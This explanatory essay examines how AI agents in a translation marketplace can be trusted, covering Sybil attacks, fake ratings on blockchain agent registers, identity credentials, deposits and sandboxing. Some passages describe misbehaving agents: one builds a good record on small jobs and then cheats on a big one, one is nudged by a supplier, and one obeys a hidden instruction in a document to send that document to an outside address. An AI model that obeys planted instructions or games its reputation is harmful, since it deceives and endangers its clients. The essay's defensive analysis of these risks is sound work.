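An entry fee has the same effect, but it works badly when some players are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a given fee hurts a rich player only a hundredth as much as a poor one. Cheating gains 1 point, so the fee deters rich players only if they lose at least 1 point by paying it, which means poor players lose at least 100. A lifetime of honest play is worth only about 10 points, so poor players stay out.

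Friedman and Resnick therefore suggest that a trusted intermediary give each person a single, irreplaceable name for each market. With the right cryptography, the intermediary doesn't need to learn which name belongs to whom, but it must still be able to tell whether two applicants are the same person.

### One operator with many names

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* examines whether a network can tell its members apart without a central authority. A computer knows distant parties only through their messages. To verify directly that two names belong to different parties, it has to give them a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two demanding puzzles at the same time.

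Suppose a directory uses computing puzzles to check that 50 reviewers are separate agents. Each puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest reviewer, so an operator with 50 times that reviewer's computing power can solve 50 puzzles at once and pass as 50 reviewers. If the directory tests reviewers one after another, the operator can reuse a single machine for every test. If the directory instead lets three accepted reviewers vouch for a new one, an attacker that gets three names accepted can add as many more as it likes.

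Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions, such as all members having nearly equal resources and testing each other simultaneously. A central authority still needs a way to give each party only one name, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no method for this.

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites Cheng and Friedman's proof that no useful symmetric reputation score can resist Sybil attacks. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on who gave them. In a market for translators, an attacker can therefore create a fake copy of every translator and every rating. The copy of the best translator has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so a symmetric score has to rank them equally.

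A score can avoid this problem by starting from reviewers the client already trusts and counting only the trust they pass on. The attacker's copies can then gain no more trust than the attacker's links to those reviewers provide. But an honest newcomer has no such links, so the client still has no evidence about it.

### When nearly everyone has top marks

Ratings can also lose their value when nobody uses a fake name. According to Hu and colleagues, nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, and researchers attribute much of the rise in online ratings to laxer standards rather than better service. Friedman and Resnick describe one likely cause: in the early days of eBay, users hesitated to criticise people who could criticise them in return. After a mix-up, one seller sent a buyer a cheque for more than the item's price and asked him not to leave a negative comment.

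Suppose 80% of translators are good, and 98% of the good ones and 83% of the bad ones get top marks. Then 95% of all translators have top marks. A client that sees top marks can only raise its estimate that a translator is good from 80% to 82.5%.

### A public register of agents

ERC-8004, an open reputation system for AI agents, has existed since January 2026. It is a standard for public registers on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. One register gives each agent an identity and a link to a file that describes it. Another stores ratings. A third is for independent checks of agents' work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working version of it on the three blockchains studied. The paper covers every registration and rating on these blockchains up to 13 May 2026, and is the first study of the standard to include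 more than one blockchain.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with any unflagged rating | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |
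| Median cost of giving a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most of the 173,473 registrations didn't describe an agent that a client could hire. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file, and 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the agents. Bulk registration isn't necessarily fraudulent, since platforms sometimes register identities for their users. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to other addresses. Even a valid registration file only lists a service, without showing that it works.

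To identify coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent each reviewer the blockchain's currency, which reviewers need to pay the fee for submitting a rating. If X first funded Y, and Y first funded Z, they put Y and Z in the same group. They ignored first payments from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain.

A shared funder doesn't prove that reviewers have the same owner. An exchange might be the first funder of many unrelated customers, so the flagged shares could be too high. Still, some groups behaved like automated systems. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder gave 21,863 ratings to only 312 agents, and 73% of the ratings were exactly 70 points. The method can also miss coordinated groups. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave 100 points to ten agents, and 79 then made no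 further transactions.

Without the flagged ratings, only about 6,000 of the 34,461 rated agents would have any rating left. The remaining ratings may not be genuine either. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of all ratings included no evidence of a payment or a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had made a transfer of the type that the agents' main payment system uses.

### Why the ratings are so easy to fake

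The register prevents an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but they can open another account and rate it from there. Its summary function takes the plain average of the chosen ratings, and a rating can be any number up to 10³⁸, including negative numbers. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

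Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop that attack but not slower ones. To raise the average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target *t*, an attacker needs

*k* = *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

perfect ratings, rounded up. A translator with four ratings that average 85 needs two more to reach 90. The median agent in the study needed only one. On Base, this would have cost 0.27 cents, while the median agent with identifiable income had received 70 cents in payments, or 259 times as much.

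Even honest ratings are hard to compare. Under the tag "review", some users scored agents out of five and others out of 100, and a different tag recorded revenue in dollars. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the scores on the two blockchains were unrelated.

The standard's designers warned that Sybil attacks could distort the average of all ratings. They expected clients to choose which reviewers to count rather than trust that average, with help from outside services that would rate the reviewers. According to Xiong and colleagues, such services don't exist yet.

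They propose several repairs to the standard. It should define a unit and a range for each tag, use a median or a similarly robust average, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. (One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.) Each rating should refer to a real payment or task, and changing a score should cost more when more money depends on it. The standard should also limit the combined influence of reviewers with a common funder and ban ratings from accounts that share a funder with the agent's owner.

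These changes would stop the crudest attacks, but attackers could adapt. Controlling a median takes about half of an agent's ratings, and rated agents have only two to seven ratings on average. An operator can create a real payment by hiring its own agent, which costs little more than the fees. Once it knows that the system checks for reviewers with a common funding source, it can fund them from separate ones. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard but haven't tested the changes.

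Keeping the records on a blockchain makes them hard to alter but doesn't solve these problems. A blockchain can't determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct or its information is true, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*.

### A different agent behind the same name

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation would fail even if the repairs worked and every rating came from a real client, because an agent's name doesn't determine how the agent behaves. The name refers to a combination of a model, instructions, tools, memory and connecting software, and an operator can replace any of these without telling clients. The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states. Courts have never settled how to assign responsibility in such cases, and Hu and colleagues think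 agents are a harder case because they lack a single lasting body.

An operator could exploit this by building a good record with an expensive model and then switching to a cheap one. Suppose B has completed 200 jobs without a failure, which gives it a score of 0.995 in the beta reputation system. After the switch, only 60% of its jobs succeed. Its score would typically take 64 more jobs, about 26 of them failures, to fall to the 0.9 that the importer requires.

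If each new rating cuts the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, the first bad job lowers B's score to 0.83. That protects clients much better, but an honest translator who makes a single mistake would need 16 good jobs in a row to get back to 0.9.

Hu and colleagues also argue that reputation can't discipline an agent. A bad rating hurts a human seller, who remembers it and has a reason to do better next time. A language model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so a bad rating doesn't change the model, and the agent's operator can erase any record of the rating from its memory.

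But a record can be informative even if it has no disciplining effect. A car model's repair history helps buyers even though it doesn't affect how the car performs. Whether an agent's record is informative depends on how often the operator changes the agent and how much those changes affect its behavior. Hu and colleagues give good reasons to think that such changes are easy and often invisible, but they didn't measure how quickly real agents' records go out of date. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell sharply when the peers switched roles, which suggests that an outdated record can be badly misleading.

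### Could something else hold the reputation?

Clients could rate the operator instead of the agent. A translation firm can remember its bad ratings, lose business because of them and choose better models, even if it changes what runs under the agent's name. Hu and colleagues accept that this works today, when most agents have an identifiable operator. They expect it to work less well as agents hire other agents, because responsibility becomes harder to trace, and not at all for agents that nobody owns. They answer the objection that companies have reputations without having bodies by arguing that a company's reputation rests on the people who lose money or jobs when it fails. For an agent with an owner, though, that is a reason to rate the operator.

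A cheat can still start a new firm, so rating operators helps only if starting a firm costs more than registering an agent. If a firm runs several agents, a client that relies on the operator's name is also still judging each agent by its group. A firm's excellent record in translating manuals is weak evidence about the new agent it has just built for contracts. The operator's name is, however, a narrower proxy than the model's provider.

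Another option is to tie an agent's record to its configuration. Cryptographic methods could confirm which model, instructions, tools and memory the agent uses, and the system could start a new record whenever any of these change. Hu and colleagues recommend this, but acknowledge that it is unclear which changes should count. If only a new model counts, the operator can change the instructions unnoticed, but if every change counts, a useful agent may never build up a record. For example, a new translator needs eight flawless jobs to reach a score of 0.9, so one that does five jobs a week and updates its instructions every Monday would never reach that score.

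A deposit makes cheating expensive without relying on the agent's record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes a system in which an agent puts up money before it starts work. The client can challenge the result within a set period by putting up the same amount, and a panel of human experts or AI agents decides difficult disputes. An agent that loses a dispute forfeits its deposit, even if its operator has changed its model or plans to drop its name.

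However, the deposit has to be large if cheating is hard to prove. Suppose a translator can make $1,000 by selling the price list, and the importer has a 20% chance of proving it. The deposit must be at least $5,000 to remove the profit, while the job pays about $400. A large company can afford this more easily than the small firm that operates B. Friedman and Resnick also point out that deposits require an authority to decide who has misbehaved, which many people online would distrust. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable, but regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation.

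### Building a record on easy jobs

An agent's record can also mislead clients even when every rating in it is honest. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of an agent that improves its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, though they didn't measure how common this is.

| | Short menus | Contracts | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better translator | 99% of 50 sound | 85% of 50 sound | 92% sound |
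| Worse translator | 97% of 98 sound | 50% of 2 sound | 96% sound |

The translator that does worse on both kinds of job has the better overall record. A client that chose by overall record would hire it to translate a contract, a job it fails half the time. Translators would also learn to refuse contracts, because accepting them lowers their scores.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with separate credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. This would show the worse translator's record on contracts, but that record contains only two jobs. Dividing the work into more skills leaves less evidence about each one, and an experienced agent may have little or no record in most of them.

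An agent can also behave well in small deals to earn trust, then cheat in a big one. The trick is old, but Hu and colleagues point out that an agent could build the necessary record within hours. Clients can manipulate records too, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a client could hire a competitor's agent and falsely report that it failed.

### Back to the provider's name

When reputation scores become less reliable, the formula for statistical discrimination gives more weight to the group average. Suppose that A's and B's groups again average 80 and 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and that both translators have a reputation score of 85. If the score has a typical error of 10 points, the purchasing agent should expect a quality of 82.5 from A and 72.5 from B. If manipulation raises the error to 40 points, the agent should expect 80.3 from A and 61.5 from B. B's disadvantage grows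 from 10 points to about 19, even if B never manipulated any scores.

This most harms honest translators on little-known models, because a good record was their main way to overcome a poor group average. It may also do little to protect the client, because an operator can fake an unverified provider name as easily as it can buy a rating.

The formula describes what a client should do if it knows the scores are unreliable. Xiong and colleagues didn't study whether manipulated ratings changed anyone's decisions, so it isn't known whether agents discount them. An agent that trusted the ratings would depend less on the provider's name, but it might hire the translator that had bought the most favorable ratings.

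## What reduces reliance on proxies, and what does it cost?

A marketplace could remove the provider's name from every translator's card so that clients' agents can't read it. Del Giudice and colleagues proposed hiding model names from agents. Their voting groups split along labels only when the labels were visible. The marketplace could keep the names in its own records to trace a bad translation to a model or warn clients about a security flaw.

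### The price of hiding a label

If the groups really differ, hiding the label makes the client's estimates somewhat less accurate. Suppose again that translators on the famous model average 80 and those on the little-known one average 60, with equally large groups and a standard deviation of 10 in each. The purchasing agent's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 8.9 points when it has the provider's name and one test page. Without the name, it has to treat all translators as one group with an average of 70 and a wider spread, and the typical error rises to 11.5. After ten test pages, the errors are 5.3 with the name and 5.8 without it, so the name adds little once the agent has good evidence about the individual translator.

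Hiding the name can make an agent more accurate when its beliefs about the groups are wrong. If both groups average 70 but the agent believes they average 80 and 60, its typical error after one page is 12.0 points with the name and 9.4 without it.

These figures assume that the agent doesn't replace the provider's name with another proxy. In the earlier example of 20 past translators, eight of the ten on the famous model were honest, compared with six of the ten with smooth descriptions. An agent that couldn't see the provider and chose by style instead would hire an honest translator 60% of the time, down from 80%. B, with its three clumsy lines, would still lose the job. A client that reads a long sample may also recognise the provider anyway, because the best models can identify the source of most long texts by the biggest companies' models.

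A client can also have good reason to ask about the provider. A proofreading agent that runs on the same model as the translator may miss the same mistakes, so the importer would want different models for the two jobs. The marketplace could tell the importer whether the models differ without naming either.

### What happened when employers couldn't see criminal records

American "ban the box" laws are the best-studied case of hiding information from people who judge strangers. They bar employers from asking about criminal convictions on application forms, though employers may still check later. Supporters hoped employers would find it harder to reject someone they had already met. They also expected black men to benefit, because black men are more likely to have a criminal record.

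In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested this by sending about 15,000 online applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a black-sounding name and one with a white-sounding name, and assigned felony convictions at random. The table uses figures from J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* to show how often companies that had to remove the question called applicants back.

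| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 10.7% | 11.5% |
| After the law | 10.4% | 14.8% |

The racial gap grew from 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points. White applicants with a conviction gained a lot, black applicants with a conviction gained much less, and black applicants without one lost. An earlier version of the study, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), explains how Agan and Starr separated the law's effect from other changes over the same months. Many companies had never asked about convictions, so the law didn't affect their forms. Agan and Starr subtracted the change in the racial gap at those companies.

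A translation market could produce the same pattern. Suppose each translator's card shows whether it passed a security audit. Of the translators built on a famous model, 90% passed, compared with 70% of those built on a little-known one. A client accepts a translator only if the chance that it failed is at most 25%. If the cards show the audit results, the client accepts every translator that passed. If the marketplace hides the results but shows the provider, the client accepts every translator on the famous model, including the 10% that failed, and rejects every translator on the little-known one, including the 70% that passed.

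If the marketplace also hides the provider, and the groups are equally large, every translator has a 20% chance of having failed, so the client accepts them all. But a more cautious client, with a limit of 15%, would reject them all.

Ban-the-box laws hid evidence about the individual but left the group label visible, so the experiment is strong evidence against hiding test results or job records while the provider's name stays on the card. It is weaker evidence about removing the provider's name, which would hide the group label and keep the individual evidence visible. J-PAL suggests that employers could review applications with the names hidden, but notes that the effects hadn't been tested in the United States.

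The experiment also shows that when a label is hidden, judges may not switch to the best remaining proxy. Agan and Starr varied whether applicants had a high school diploma or a GED, an equivalency certificate. A GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, yet it made no difference to callbacks. Employers also appeared to exaggerate the racial difference in conviction rates. A purchasing agent that can't see the provider might likewise rely on a smooth style and overlook a more informative sign, such as how long the operator has been in business.

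It is less certain whether the laws also reduced black men's employment. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of “ban the box”*, used a national survey and the different dates on which states and cities adopted the policy to estimate that it reduced employment among black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the earlier study's data on the laws' dates and coverage. The estimate from the original survey hardly changed, but a second national survey showed no clear effect, and the difference between the two surveys was too large to be chance. The correction doesn't affect the callback experiment.

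Doleac and Hansen also found that the harm was greater when unemployment was high and smaller where black people made up more of the population. They suggest that employers avoid a whole group only when they have enough other applicants. Similarly, a purchasing agent sorting 200 catalogue entries could drop every translator built on a little-known model and still have enough to choose from, but if it found only two specialists in technical Korean, the same rule might leave it with none.

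### Adding evidence about the individual

The opposite policy is to give judges more information. A 2015 study by Wozniak, cited by Doleac and Hansen, found that black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests, with the largest effects among low-skilled black men. The tests, which many people had expected to hurt black applicants, let those who didn't use drugs prove it to employers who would otherwise have guessed from their race.

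A test can help a less trusted group even if that group scores lower than others, as long as it scores higher than the judge expected. If the purchasing agent expects translators on the little-known model to average 60 and they average 65 on a good test, those translators gain from it even if translators on the famous model average 80. Autor and Scarborough studied a national company that introduced personality tests, on which minority applicants tend to score lower. The tests didn't change the racial mix of the people the company hired, and the new employees were more productive.

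Better evidence about individuals hurts the members of a group who do badly on it. According to an earlier version of Agan and Starr's paper, Finlay found that black people without a criminal record did better in states that put records online. But the overall effect on young black men's employment appeared to be negative, because those with a record lost more than the others gained. A marketplace that publishes test results should expect some weaker translators on little-known models to lose work they now get because clients can't tell them from better ones.

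A good test costs less per client when many clients share it. If the 60-page contract costs $400, the 59-page test that the importer needed to be reasonably sure of catching a careless translator costs about $390. If a marketplace ran the test once for 40 clients, it would cost each of them less than $10. The marketplace would need fresh pages for each test and would have to retest the agent whenever the operator changed it. Hu and Rong recommend starting a new probation period after every major update.

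More evidence reduces a proxy's influence but may not remove it. In Song and colleagues' shopping tests, agents still favoured the same retailer after they saw identical prices. Soffer and colleagues found that making an agent reason before it answers also reduces the influence of labels. The extra reasoning takes more time and computing.

### What a signature proves

The purchasing agent could also guess less if it could verify what a card says. A card's signature identifies only a key, but a credential adds a statement signed by someone else, such as that the key belongs to the firm that operates B. Further proofs can show that the agent runs a registered version of its software, or that a person authorised it to spend up to a certain amount.

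Each of these rules out a kind of fraud. An impostor can't copy B's credential, and an operator can't claim to run one program while running another. But none of them shows that B will translate the liability clause correctly. Hu and Rong observe that an agent could correctly prove that it had followed a harmful policy.

The Agent Name Service (ANS), a proposed standard that is now a Linux Foundation project, would build such checks on the system that links web addresses to computers. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) writes that ANS lets a business verify who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version and whether either has changed. That would partly address the problem of a different agent behind the same name. Sine gives the example of a supplier that buys a company's procurement agent, leaves its software and web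 domain unchanged, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's products. Checking ownership could reveal the sale, which a check of the software alone would miss.

Verification can also make clients rely more on the provider, because it turns a doubtful claim into a reliable one. Suppose translators on the famous model average 80 points and those on the little-known one average 60, but 30% of the translators that name the famous model really run on the little-known one. Translators that name the famous model then average 74, so a client that knows this should rate them 14 points above those that admit to using the little-known model. Verifying every name widens the gap to 20 points, which helps honest translators on the famous model but puts B at a greater disadvantage.

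A "verified" badge may itself become a proxy. Suppose it costs an operator $2,000 a year in fees and staff time. That is 20 cents per translation for a company that does 10,000 a year, but $40 for one that does 50, or a tenth of what it charges. If many small firms go without the badge, a client that requires it will exclude them even if their work is just as good. Language models may also read too much into badges, as the models in Soffer and colleagues' study did with unproven labels such as "safety-audited".

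Hu and Rong see the same danger in credentials generally. A few issuers can become choke points, a credential can stay valid after the agent stops behaving well, and a yes-or-no badge doesn't show how competent an agent is at a particular task. They favour short-lived credentials from many issuers. They also point out that the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for agents that buy things, initially relies on lists of approved participants, which makes it harder for others to join and may give platforms more power.

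### Standards in progress, and who sells them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core standards, does much of the technical work. One of its groups maintains OAuth, the protocol that lets people give an application access to an account without sharing their password. The group has been reconsidering OAuth's assumptions for agents that act with less human involvement, but Flanagan (2026) stresses in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that a proposal under discussion isn't an accepted standard.

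*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that participants at the November meeting discussed whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The distinction matters when B starts a second agent to translate the appendix, because the client has to decide whether B's credential covers that agent. Another session, on tracing what agents do on someone's behalf, was at an earlier stage. Its agenda covered the scope and charter of a possible working group and allowed no presentations of draft solutions.

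Identification also reduces privacy. Flanagan worries that services could link several agents' activities to each other and to the person behind them. The services might then learn what that person wanted, under what constraints, and which decisions the person was willing to delegate. For example, an importer's competitors could learn a lot from a list of every contract the importer's agent had sent for translation. Flanagan notes that an agent can often prove it has permission to do something without revealing who granted it.

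Many people who promote identity for agents have something to sell. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells web domains and contributed to ANS, as his article discloses. "Know Your Agent" schemes, named after the identity checks that banks run on customers, also have commercial backers, and *Know Your Agent* (2025) is a pitch from Dock, an identity company. Of the 16 products in Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026), 14 are commercial. *Reflections on AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe 2026* (Caballero, 2026) describes a conference on agent standards where sponsors supplied most of the main-stage programme. Caballero attended for a foundation that itself promotes a form of digital identity.

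A commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and some of its supporters have no product to sell. For example, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post for the US standards agency NIST, also calls for a strong identity foundation for agents. But vendors have less reason to discuss what identity can't do, or how a badge would affect small competitors.

### Making strangers less dangerous

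A client that limits what a translator can do needs to know less about the translator. The importer's agent needed 90% confidence that a translator was sound before risking its price list, but only 50% after it removed the price pages. At 50%, it can hire either a translator it considers 85% likely to be sound or one it considers 65% likely to be, so its beliefs about their providers no longer affect whether they are eligible.

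Hu and Rong compare such limits with the five other bases for trust between agents. The table lists the main weaknesses they identify and what each basis would require of a new translator.

| Basis of trust | Main weakness | What a new translator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Anyone can make false claims | A card |
| Third-party credentials | Depend on the issuer and can be out of date | An issuer's approval |
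| Cryptographic proof | Costly, and shows what ran, not whether it was good | Extra computing and a task that software can check |
| Collateral | Favours rich agents and works only after the harm | Money |
| Reputation | Slow to build and open to fake ratings | Past clients |
| Technical limits | Make the agent less useful | Willingness to work with less access |

A small new operator can always offer a card and accept limits, but it may lack everything else in the last column, so limits are unusually fair to newcomers. Limits also make deposits more affordable. The importer needed a deposit of at least $5,000 to protect a price list worth $1,000. If what remains in the document is worth only $50 to a competitor, a deposit of $250 is enough.

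But limits work much better against bad intentions than against bad work. Even if the importer isolates B from its files, blocks it from the internet and caps its payment, B can still return a contract with the wrong warranty period. Hu and Rong acknowledge that limits can't neutralise harmful content in a channel the agent is allowed to use. Limits also reduce what the agent can achieve. A translator that can't see the price pages may not notice that a discount clause refers to them, and one that can't browse the web can't check the current name of a part. Auth0's *agents can be useful or secure* attributes the success of the agent OpenClaw to the same broad access that makes such agents vulnerable.

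### Work set aside for newcomers

Even with all these measures, a client that always picks the translator that looks best may never learn that it has misjudged a group. It could reserve some jobs for translators it doesn't know. Suppose it buys 200 translations a year and reserves ten for translators on little-known models. It believes 60% of their work is sound, compared with 90% for its usual suppliers. A sound translation is worth $1,000, and a bad one costs $1,000 once the price pages are gone.

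If the client's belief is correct, each reserved job costs it $600 on average, or $6,000 for all ten. Without the limit on losses, a bad translation would cost $9,000 and the total would be $30,000. In return, the client gets evidence about how much of the group's work is sound. There is a 93% chance that at least eight of the ten translations will be sound if the true share is 90%, but only a 17% chance if it is 60%.

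Further work depends on the results of these trials, unlike with a quota, so developers have a reason to take care. Hu and Rong describe a similar approach for individual agents, which start with read-only access in an isolated environment and gain permissions as they behave well. They also suggest giving small trial jobs to agents that make promising claims.

However, if every new name qualifies for a reserved job, an operator can do careless work, collect the fee and come back under another name. The marketplace could limit each operator to one such job, but then it has to know who the operators are. This is one reason a marketplace may need identity checks even if they don't measure the quality of anyone's work.

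### Identity or limits

People who design these systems disagree about whether to rely mainly on identity or on limits. Those who favor identity argue that somebody must be answerable when things go wrong. If B leaks the price list and nobody knows who runs B, the importer has no one to sue and can't prevent the same operator from returning. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the industry group FIDO Alliance, lists three requirements: a verifiable identity for every agent, a defined scope of authority, and a way to trace each action to a person who can withdraw that authority. He warns against adding these later. American payment cards used magnetic stripes, which didn't secure individual transactions, and the industry switched to chips only after fraud losses had passed $16 billion.

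One reason to limit what agents can do is that even a correctly identified agent can do harm. Suppose the Korean manual contains a hidden instruction to send the whole document to an outside address. B's signature is valid, its operator is honest and its software matches the registered version, but B may still obey the instruction. Blocking outside connections would stop B from sending the document. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that an identity layer can establish which agent is making a request, but not whether the service should allow it. Auth0, which sells identity services, also says that identity and broad access rules are no longer enough, and proposes granting permissions for each task.

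Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral* adds that agents change as they gather context, and that an attack through text can persist across sessions. It therefore proposes a new identity for every mission. This would contain the damage from a hijacked agent but also prevent the agent from building a record, unless the operator kept a lasting identity of its own.

The two camps partly agree. Shikiar's second requirement is a limit on conduct, and VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), which Cisco sponsored, calls for permission at the level of individual actions as well as credentials. They disagree about how much a client is protected by being able to pursue the other party afterwards. Suppose a known operator gives the importer a 40% chance of recovering its $9,000. The expected loss falls to $5,400, and the confidence the importer needs falls from 90% to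 84%. Removing the price pages lowered the confidence needed to 50%. When a client can limit the loss, doing so reduces its reliance on the provider as a proxy more than recourse does. But if the translator has to see the whole contract, recourse may be the only protection left.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on agents that produce and spread knowledge, proposes basing trust primarily on demonstrated competence and on claims that others can check, supported by systems that record provenance. A translation agent, for example, could return each English clause beside its Korean original and mark doubtful terms, so that a second agent or a bilingual engineer can check the risky passages quickly. This helps catch careless work, which neither a signature nor a sandbox can detect.

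Hu and Rong would combine the mechanisms and require stronger safeguards as the possible harm grows. A client could rely on B's self-description when asking it about public information. For a small, reversible payment, the client would also require a signed order, a receipt and perhaps a small refundable deposit. Before B handled the full contract, the client would require proofs of what B had done and a deposit or insurance that matched the worst loss. People would have to approve any action on which lives depend. Reputation could help to rank candidates at every level, but it would never replace the other safeguards.

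Under such rules, B could start with small jobs despite having no record and no well-known provider. The rules only determine which translators are eligible, so the purchasing agent still has to choose among them. Hu and Rong have proposed this scheme but haven't tested it, so we don't know how much the provider's name would influence the agent's choice when both A and B qualify.
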